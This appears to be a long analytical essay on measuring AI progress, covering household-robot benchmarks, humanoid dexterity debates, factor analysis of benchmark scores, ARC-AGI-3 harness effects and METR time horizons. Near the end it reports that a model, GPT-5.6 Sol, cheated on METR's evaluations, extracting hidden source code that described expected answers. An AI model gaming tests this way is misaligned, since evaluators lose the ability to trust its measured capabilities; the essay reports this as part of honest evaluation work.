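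The model also has to track its progress through the task. A closed fridge looks much the same whether the food is already inside or still on the table. The model predicts the current stage of the task from the images and the task code, and combines several predictions by vote so that one wrong prediction doesn't send it back to the beginning. In 2025 the team divided each demonstration into equal slices of time. When they compared these slices with the steps people were carrying out, they found that, on average, only half the frames in a slice belonged to its most common step. For 2026 they replaced the slices with 413 stages based on the steps.

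A smaller network then produces the movement. It outputs 630 values, 30 for each of the 21 numbers, which cover about a second. Like OmniXtreme, it uses flow matching to turn random noise into commands. In training, the network receives demonstrated commands blended with noise and learns to predict the difference between the two.

Flow matching helps because people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach around a bottle on the left and half on the right, a network that learned the average would drive the hand into the bottle. Different random starting points can instead lead to different movements, each resembling something a person did. Each new chunk must also fit with the movements the robot is already set to make, so the arm doesn't jerk when one chunk replaces another.

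### Results on household tasks

Each BEHAVIOR task has a list of conditions that must hold at the end. The Q-score is the share of conditions the robot met, so meeting three out of four gives 0.75. The contest also reports how often the robot completed the whole task. The results below are for tests the teams could not see in advance. The 2025 scores come from BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, and the 2026 scores come from *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* by He, Ye and colleagues (2026), who came second.

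| | 2025 winner | 2026 runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Trials | 500 | 2,000 |
| Time limit, compared with a person's average | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Average Q-score | 0.26 | 0.615 |
| Tasks completed | 12.4% | 41.2% |

This is a large gain in a year, and the winning score in 2026 was higher still. Failed runs also got further. If completed runs count as 1, the runner-up's other runs must have averaged about 0.35, compared with about 0.16 for the 2025 winner. But a household robot would be little help if it left most jobs unfinished, with about two thirds of the conditions unmet when it failed.

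Part of the improvement came from longer training. Larchenko and colleagues, who won in 2025, thought their winning model was undertrained. On the same 50 tasks, with the same demonstrations, their 2026 model raised the Q-score from 0.260 to 0.371. It scored 0.392 on all 100 tasks. In *What Actually Matters?*, Hammele, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested another model based on the 2025 winner and got a similar 0.39, so this score seems reliable for this design.

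He and colleagues used a different kind of model, Cosmos 3, which predicts future video along with the robot's actions. They added small sets of extra parameters for picking, placing, opening and closing, and a separate program to estimate progress. They did not test each part separately, so the full 0.615 can't be credited to video prediction.

The simulator also rules out inaccurate friction, a common explanation for failure, because the robot trains and takes its test in the same simulated world. The robot has to carry out several minutes of connected steps, and small errors accumulate, as they do when language models work on long jobs. According to the Robot Learning Collective, the team that won in 2025, the demonstrations include only successes. A model trained on them learns little about how to recover from mistakes such as dropping a cup.

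Language models can help with that. Larchenko and colleagues let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control the robot on 14 tasks, using tools for observation and movement. Astra averaged a Q-score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for their own model. They had chosen those tasks because Astra did better on them in trials, so the gap would be smaller on a fair sample. With some of Astra's results included, their entry scored 0.446, completed 27.3% of the tasks and came ninth. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) compared methods on five BEHAVIOR tasks, with 100 attempts each. A fine-tuned π0.5 succeeded 7 times, and a system that used the language model Kimi K3 as its planner succeeded 37 times.

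In these results, robots with similar hardware did much better with a better planner, which suggests that robots fail partly because they choose the wrong step or don't notice that a step went wrong. But better planning still takes a lot of time and computation. In another system, described by He and colleagues, Astra controlled the robot and completed 37% of the 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. It used over 70 million tokens and 400 minutes per task, including preparation, while people needed about six minutes.

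### Tests on real robots

A real laboratory can't automatically restart a scene 2,000 times, and a laboratory that tests its own robot also chooses the table and the objects. RoboArena partly addresses these problems by spreading the tests over different places. According to He and colleagues, it ranks policies by double-blind comparisons, in which evaluators judge which of two policies did better without knowing which is which. This is a good safeguard against favouritism, but it shows only which policy did better, and that policy may still have failed the task.

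Robots are harder to test in homes than in laboratories because every kitchen is different. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence presented π0.5 as a model that could control a mobile robot and clean up in places outside its training data. For *Evaluating π0 in the Wild*, the University of Pennsylvania's PAL Lab had an earlier model, π0, fold a newspaper in a workspace it had never seen. The researchers were largely impressed. These results suggest that the models can generalise, but a robot for sale would need a measured success rate across many homes.

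The best-known test of everyday skills comes from Holson. He was disappointed by the first World Humanoid Robot Games because people really want robots to do their chores. In September 2025 he published 15 tasks in five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. They range from pushing open a door with a round knob to peeling an orange by hand. Entrants had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a robot completing a task autonomously in no more than ten times Holson's own time.

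IHMC Robotics won the first medal by getting through the round-knob door in 18 seconds. In December, Physical Intelligence released videos of its robots using a key, washing a greasy pan and going through a self-closing door, all gold-medal tasks. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* puts the company's total at 11 of the 15 tasks. Its robots could not hang up a dress shirt because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve. They peeled the orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules.

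On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through the tasks, but the company does not say how many attempts it made. Holson's rules require only one good video, so a robot that fails about half the time can still win a medal. Some conditions were also easier than the ones Holson set. The robot picked the key up from a table instead of having it dropped into its hand, and some robots were fixed in place.

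Even so, Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more, and had put the dress shirt 3 to 10 years away. He has since published a harder set of tasks. He still considers reliability and safety the biggest obstacles. A robot that can turn one sock inside out may fail with another sock, on a different table or in different light. He told Scientific American that each step towards general use seems to take about ten times as much data.

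### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, who has built humanoids since the 1990s, made the best-known case against current training methods three months before those videos came out. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that companies such as Figure and Tesla can't teach robots dexterity by showing them videos of people using their hands.

Brooks argues that engineers had put the data into a suitable form before machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, although enthusiasts describe these as cases where a program learned everything from raw data. Speech systems cut sound into short frames and separate the frequencies, a technique that grew out of the telephone network. Image systems use a structure, modelled on the visual cortex, that recognises a cat equally well in any corner of a picture. Language models work on tokens, which depend on the invention of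 writing. People have long recorded sounds, images and words for others to hear, see or read later, but they have no comparable way to record touch.

Brooks says human dexterity relies heavily on touch. A hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip. In films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles and takes about four times as long. A video of her hands would show the movements but not the pressures that guided them. Brooks adds that people also follow plans and use touch to adjust them, while most robots learn to go directly from sensor readings to the next action.

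He concludes that humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years from their first profitable use. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in this debate, as do the companies he criticises.

The Physical Intelligence results are strong evidence against part of this. Holson had chosen the key and the peanut butter sandwich because he thought they would require a sense of force, but the company's robots have no force sensors. Instead, a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, shows the bread giving way when a knife presses into it, and the model can use that to judge force. The match films also fit the idea that sight can partly replace touch better than Brooks suggests, since the woman did light the match. However, she could still feel with the rest of her hand, and taking four times as long would be a serious handicap in a factory.

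His objection to video has held up better. Physical Intelligence trained its robots on robot demonstrations, which include the motor commands that videos of people lack. In December 2025 the company also reported that its models get better at learning from human video as they grow. If that continues, Brooks will be wrong about video as a supplement to robot demonstrations, though he could still be right that video alone is not enough.

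### Goldberg's data gap and the laboratories' reply

Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, believe that the methods behind chatbots will soon produce humanoid surgeons, factory workers and butlers, according to The Robot Report. Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, agrees that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he doubts it will happen soon.

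A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest set of robot data he knew of in 2025 held about one year. At that rate, he writes, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much training data for a robot as ChatGPT had. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but extracting precise three-dimensional hand movements from flat images is an unsolved problem.

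The 100,000 years is a comparison rather than a forecast, because robots could collect the data faster. Ten thousand robots recording around the clock would collect that much in ten years. A fleet of that size is realistic, since Unitree and its Chinese rival AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000 robots in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported by PBS. Goldberg also says the data has to be varied, which is harder to achieve. General-purpose robots could collect varied data while they worked, but nobody has them yet.

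He proposes starting with narrower jobs and combining learning with conventional engineering, such as explicitly calculating how an arm should move. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has used this approach to gather 22 years of data in four years, while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. The machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and the data may be of limited use for teaching a robot to wash dishes.

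Laboratories that train large models reply that a robot doesn't need its own 100,000 years, because it starts with what the model learned from the web and from other robot tasks. Physical Intelligence needed under nine hours of new data for most of Holson's tasks. An ordinary vision-language model trained on the same tasks without the earlier robot training never succeeded, and got only 9% of the way on average. The model with that training succeeded 52% of the time, which is good evidence that data from other tasks helps. Physical Intelligence also quotes a customer whose robots improved with each version from π0 to π0.6, with "no signs of slowing down", though that customer still has a team that steps in remotely when its robots need help.

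None of this shows how much data a reliable robot would need. If Holson is right that each step towards general use takes ten times as much, the nine hours for one task would become 900 after two steps, or more than five weeks of continuous recording. More pre-training might lower that figure, but a single comparison with and without robot data can't show by how much.

A shortage of data is now the best-supported explanation for Moravec's paradox. Lack of touch looks less important than it did in 2025, at least for tasks where a camera can see objects bend. Contact with unfamiliar objects is still difficult, though more varied data might help. But the BEHAVIOR robots had nearly 20 hours of demonstrations per task, in a world with unchanging physics, and still left most tasks unfinished. More demonstrations of success may not be enough unless robots also learn to keep track of a long job and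 repair their mistakes.

### What humanoids are paid to do

Humanoids already bring in money on stage and in some warehouses. But the shipment figures don't show how many do useful work, because they count a robot bought for research or dancing the same as one on a production line. Yu Chao, chief executive of Lumos Robotics, told SBS that a robot has real value only once it can work in real settings, and that "simply running and jumping does not improve efficiency."

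Robots without legs, such as Ambi's sorting machines, do much of the paid handling work. Wheels are enough on a flat floor and are safer near people. Holson points out that a humanoid falls down if it loses power, and may have to swing a leg fast enough to hurt somebody when it tries to stay upright. He prefers a wheeled base with arms and a head.

Hyundai Motor Group, which owns Boston Dynamics, plans to put Atlas to work at its new plant in Georgia in 2028. According to Ko, the robot will begin by sorting parts and arranging them in sequence, and Hyundai aims to have it do more precise assembly from 2030. It makes sense to start with sorting, which only requires putting parts in the right place. Assembly requires making them fit, often within a tolerance much finer than the 1 to 3 cm that Holson estimated for learned manipulation in 2025.

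Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, expects faster progress. On 22 October 2026, he said a breakthrough in physical AI was most likely within one to two years, or two to three, according to Mint (2026). He added that robots could have their "ChatGPT moment" as early as 2027. Wang sells robots, which gives him a reason to be optimistic, but his forecast doesn't contradict Brooks's. Wang is predicting a breakthrough in what robots can learn, and Brooks's ten years is the time until they are used profitably. Holson has cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. He doesn't go lower because a working demonstration can come years before a product. Waymo's self-driving cars were on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

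## Whether the milestones reflect one general capability

A robot that can do a backflip may still be unable to wash a pan. Language models' abilities seem more closely linked, because a model that scores higher than others in law usually scores higher in medicine and programming too. If one underlying capability raises all these scores, passing an exam is also some evidence of how well a model would do on tasks that nobody has tested.

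### The case for a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of his work, splits each score into two parts:

score = loading × general factor + remainder

The score here is the number of points above or below the test's average. Each model has one value of the general factor, which is the same for every test. Each test has one loading, which is higher when the test depends more on that factor. The remainder covers everything else, such as luck or a strength in one subject.

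In the invented example below, each test has an average score of 60. The loading is 10 points for law and medicine but 5 for programming.

| Model | General factor | Law | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.4 | 51 | 47 | 48 |
| B | −0.2 | 53 | 51 | 64 |
| C | 0.2 | 57 | 69 | 66 |
| D | 1.4 | 79 | 73 | 62 |

In law, model D scored 19 points above average. The general factor accounts for 10 × 1.4 = 14 of those points, leaving a remainder of 5. In programming, the factor alone would put D 7 points above average, but D scored only 2 above. The remainder of −5 put it behind two generally weaker models.

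The variance of a test is the average squared distance of its scores from their mean, which is 125 for law. The factor values in this example have a variance of 1, so the general factor contributes its loading squared, which is 100, or 80% of the variance in law. It also accounts for 80% in medicine but only 50% in programming, for an average of 70%. Researchers start with only the scores and use a program to search for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between the tests.

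Real benchmark results give similar shares. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 12 tests and found that a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found 75% for eight sets of Danish-language tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, compared with the 40% to 60% it gives for people, but it covers only 19 models and five benchmarks.

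Some results fit a single factor less well. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) needed three factors to describe the performance of 29 models. They interpreted these as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on a programming benchmark and a test of difficult general knowledge had a correlation of 0.04, although some correlations in that study are based on as few as five models.

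### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A plain average wouldn't work, because models have taken different tests and 60% on a hard benchmark can be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. The index instead uses a formula from educational testing, where students often sit different papers:

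expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. A program estimates all these values together from the published scores. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the program assigns the second a higher difficulty and adjusts upward the capability estimate of any model tested only on that one.

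Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4, so a model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above them. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so the model's expected score is 1/(1 + e^−0.37), or 59%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, which gives 72%. The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, since Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

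Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest ECI in November 2026, at 173.4, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 169.8, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Given the slopes above, a model at 173.4 should score about 90% on WeirdML and more than 99% on ARC-AGI. The order of the top two is uncertain, because they are only 3.6 points apart and the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's mid-2026 figures for leading models were about six points wide.

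The ECI is a good summary if general capability exists, but it isn't independent evidence of general capability, because its formula gives each model a single capability value. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its field. Developers can also inflate the index by training for particular benchmarks. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four abilities instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models. The Spanish exam questions raised the same problem on a smaller scale.

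### Size and training effort

A general factor in language models' scores might mainly measure how much their developers invested. If children aged 5 to 15 took a vocabulary test, did some sums and ran a race, their scores would rise together, and factor analysis would find a strong general factor that mostly reflected age. Similarly, language models with more parameters and more training do better at almost everything, and their developers work on all the well-known benchmarks at once. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which applies factor analysis to models, describes the analogy with human test-takers as mathematical rather than cognitive.

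Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested how much of the factor is model size, using 4,395 openly available models with under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The models were scored on 19 sets of multiple-choice tasks. In one set, the model has to detect sarcasm, and in another it has to identify a shape from the code that draws it. The average correlation between scores on two sets was 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between two sets that involve recalling details from a list, and the lowest was 0.11.

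Kearns then predicted each score from the model's number of parameters alone and correlated the prediction errors, and the average correlation fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the tendency for models that do well on one test to do well on others, but much of that tendency remains among models of equal size.

An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tests shared. Most of the percentages above are of total variance, so they aren't directly comparable with this one. Model size explained about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns concluded that the factor is largely a stand-in for size, and built an alternative analysis in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn produce the scores. He also rescaled the scores, because accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. In this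 version no factor dominated, and the largest three accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

Rescaling the scores was probably the main reason the dominant factor broke up. When Kearns rescaled them but left size out, the largest factors had almost the same shares as when size was included (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor was gone even without size. The result still calls for caution about the studies above, because the apparent strength of a general factor depends partly on how the analyst treats the scores.

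His prediction test is better evidence that the factors contain more than size, because models' scores on other tasks predicted their performance much better than size did. He hid one set of tasks at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden set to predict the highest 20%. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56. The error was 1.47 with a standard summary of the other scores and 1.16 with his own method, but the difference between these two was not statistically significant.

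Training may explain much of the difference in ability between models that size doesn't. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model, from February 2023, scores 96 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, from July 2024, scores 115. Kearns counted parameters but not training text or computation, so he couldn't separate a general ability from the effect of better training.

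The reason for the correlation may not matter much to someone choosing a model. If models that do well in law also tend to do well in medicine, a law score helps predict performance in medicine. But a factor describes differences between models. If every model fails a task, their scores hardly differ, so the task has almost no influence on the factor, even if the task is important.

### ARC-AGI-3 as a check

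ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, tests how well a system learns in environments it has not seen before. The system acts step by step and has to work out what its actions do. When the test came out, the models with the best exam results made almost no progress on it: Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%, GPT-5.4 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 0.25%, according to the technology blog Noqta. If exam scores reflected a general ability to learn, these models should have done better.

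The scores then rose quickly. The later ones in this table come from ARC Prize.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

These scores are not all comparable because they depend on the harness. The harness is the program that connects a model to the test. It shows the model the environment, carries out the action the model chooses, and controls what the model can remember from earlier steps. For example, a model might work out at step 10 that a switch opens a door. If the harness deletes that reasoning, the model may have to work it out again at step 11.

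GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup that discarded its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI ran the test with a setup that kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. The same model scored 38.3%, according to Noqta. ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard setup, without any company's special settings, to make comparisons fair.

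ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now describes two harnesses. The Standard harness passes on only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. According to Mowshowitz, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the Standard harness and 97.7% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter better shows what a model can do with a good memory system. Both scores are far above those at launch, so the harness explains only part of the rise.

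The ARC Prize team credits Opus 5's jump in July to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model translated tasks into algebraic notation and solved five environments that no model had solved before. This supports the view that the milestones reflect one general capability, because algebra is useful for many tasks besides this test. Training for similar environments could also have contributed, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

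Models with similar scores on one of the three ARC-AGI tests don't always have similar scores on the others, either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, both have 96.5% on the first ARC-AGI. On the second, Sonnet has 83.9% and Inkling has 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet has 72.44% and Inkling has 2.55%. ARC Prize's results list doesn't give the harness for each score, so different harnesses may account for some of that gap. Still, two models with nearly equal puzzle scores may differ greatly in how well they learn in a new environment.

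In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game and reported that AI systems struggled to learn from experience. GPT-6 and its successors came out later and may do better, but a single good result on learning shouldn't settle whether the milestones reflect one general capability.

### Whether exams and robot feats share a factor

Factor analysis requires the same systems to take every test, but almost no system has attempted both exams and acrobatics. The policy that guided a Unitree G1 through a parkour course cannot read a question about contract law, and a language model by itself has no body to control. Exam scores and sprint times have both improved since 2025, but any two technologies that improved over the same period would show a similar correlation.

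Manipulation is a better comparison, because some robots use a language model as a planner or as the base of a vision-language-action model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives four language models' scores on RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-arm robot from camera images. It also gives their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects.

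| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Remote Labor Index | RoboDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% | 39.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% | 29.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% | 27.6% |

The four models rank in the same order on the freelance projects and the robot tasks. The exam ranking differs only in placing Fable 5.1 above Astra. A factor common to mental and physical tasks would produce this pattern, but the comparison includes only four models, three of them from the company that published the table, and the robot is simulated.

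Anthropic also claims that Fable 5.2 did better on RoboDojo than most AI systems built specifically to control robots, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. If independent tests confirm this, it will be the best evidence yet that what models learn from text and pictures carries over to handling objects. Astra's results as a planner in simulated homes also suggest that this learning carries over.

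The overlap is probably in recognising objects, choosing the next step and noticing when something has gone wrong. A rehearsed backflip requires none of these skills, but it does require dozens of commands a second, whereas Astra needed hours for household tasks that take people minutes. A language model might well choose when a robot should jump, but a fast control policy would still have to carry out the jump. Exam results are therefore some evidence about how well a robot plans, if the robot uses the model that took the exams, but almost no evidence about how well it balances.

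### How much a pass should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. Let "general" mean that a system can do most kinds of intellectual work, and "narrow" that it can't. This is a crude division, but it keeps the arithmetic simple:

P(general | pass) = P(pass | general) × P(general) / P(pass)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system is general. Suppose also that general systems pass a certain exam 95% of the time and narrow systems pass it 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 would be general and 190 of those would pass, while 80 of the 800 narrow systems would pass. General systems would therefore account for 190 of the 270 passes, so a pass raises the probability that the system is general from 20% to about 70%.

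If narrow systems pass 70% of the time, 560 of them would pass, along with 190 general systems. The probability that a passing system is general then rises to only 25% (190 of 750). General systems are equally likely to pass in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often narrow systems pass.

| How often narrow systems pass | Probability of "general" after a pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 70% |
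| 70% | 25% |
| 95% | 20% |

A backflip belongs near the bottom of this table because control policies that can only follow movements already perform backflips. The failures on altered questions, and the gap between GPT-4's exam results and its work, are reasons to put professional exams below the place near the top where they might once have seemed to belong. ARC-AGI-3 was closer to the top when it was new, but it moves down if developers learn to train for it specifically.

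Passing several exams is also weaker evidence of a general capability than it seems. If a second exam were independent of the first, and narrow systems again passed 10% of the time, a second pass would raise the probability that a system is general from 70% to 96%. But a narrow system that passes one multiple-choice medical exam is likely to pass another. If 90% of the narrow systems that passed the first exam also pass the second, the probability rises only to about 71%. A very different test, such as a month of bookkeeping in an unfamiliar company, would usually provide more evidence than another exam.

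## What a milestone says about the pace of later progress

A pass or a record shows when a system crossed a line, but not how fast it was improving. Suppose two models reach a pass mark of 70% this month, and a year ago one scored 69% and the other 30%. The headlines would be the same, but anyone forecasting next year's scores would want to know each model's earlier score.

A pass mark can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an exam has 200 questions and a candidate needs 140 right answers to pass. A model with a 65% chance of getting each question right has about an 8% chance of passing. If its chance of getting each question right rises to 75%, its chance of passing rises to about 96%.

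### Why scores flatten near the top

An exam score can't keep rising at the same rate, because it can't go above 100%. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, each equal gain in capability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same amount. If each gain triples the odds, for example, a score of 50% rises to 75%, then 90%, then about 96%.

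| Step | Odds of a right answer | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 1 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 15 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 2.4 |

All four steps are equally large on the underlying scale, but someone who watched only the scores would conclude that progress had nearly stopped. Below 50%, progress instead appears to accelerate sharply, because two steps of the same size raise a model's score from 10% to 25% and then to 50%.

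Progress is also hard to tell from luck near the maximum score. On a 200-question exam, a rise from 50% to 75% is more than five times the standard error, the typical size of a difference produced by chance alone. A rise from 96.4% to 98.8% is only about one and a half times the standard error. And if 2% of the official answers are wrong, a candidate who answers every question correctly scores 98%, less than the model in the last row. Letter grades reach their limit even sooner, since a model that earns A+s, as o3 did in Maryland, cannot get a higher grade.

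Unlike an exam, a race has no maximum score, but physics limits how fast robots can run. The winning robot's speed in Beijing's half marathon tripled in a year, and tripling it again would mean running at about 75 km/h.

### A scale measured in human working time

When models get close to the maximum score on a benchmark, researchers write a harder one, but the new scores aren't comparable with the old. The scores therefore can't show a long-term trend, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, tried to solve this by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success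 rate.

The shortest tasks in METR's test take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. Research problems are at the other end of the range, and most experts can make progress on them in eight hours. Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

METR first has to find out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals to attempt the task, usually about four times in all, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For 20 and 80 minutes this is 40, the square root of 20 × 80.) For 29% of the tasks it couldn't get valid timings and used an expert's figure instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each model then attempts every task about six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a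 failure. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time a human takes to do the task. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half.

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average β on the original tasks is about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would then complete 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate would be 80% on tasks of about 24 minutes and 99% on tasks of about 36 seconds.

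The last figure depends heavily on the formula. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) considers a simpler model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task. Under that assumption, a two-hour horizon at 50% implies about 39 minutes at 80% and 1 minute 44 seconds at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

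METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, though people often take it to mean that a model can work alone for that long. The model is typically several times faster than the human when it succeeds. The horizon is set at a 50% success rate, but a model's chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third.

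### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR (2026) got the same long-run figure, 196 days, when it repeated the calculation with more tasks but kept its old estimates for the earliest models.

Horizons grow about elevenfold in two years if they double every seven months, and 64-fold if they double every four. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. Reaching a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours, would take roughly 6.5 more doublings, which is nearly four years at the slower rate and a little over two at the faster one.

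*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for several well-known models. The last column below shows the doubling time calculated from each model's estimate and the one above it.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
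| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

These four points seem to show steady acceleration, but METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The last doubling time is about eight months if the true value is 5 hours, and about six weeks if it is 66 hours. Lee concludes that the recent acceleration may be real or a statistical artefact.

Equal jumps on this scale may also represent unequal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for models. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both jumps are tenfold. Much of the gap between GPT-4 and o1 falls within the 2-to-30-minute range,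 so the table probably overstates progress before 2025.

They estimated each model's ability directly from which tasks it solved, rescaled the results, and got almost the same upward trend as METR. But they see no reason why the pattern should continue for longer tasks. Forty-hour tasks might be no harder for models than twenty-hour ones, or far harder.

### Where the tasks run out

A time horizon has no maximum in principle, but METR's tasks limit how long a horizon it can measure. It needs some tasks that the model fails, and only five of the 228 in Time Horizon 1.1 take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

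Cheating makes the estimates less reliable. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats such attempts, and METR considers neither figure a reliable measure. The two figures differ by about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the faster rate.

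Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

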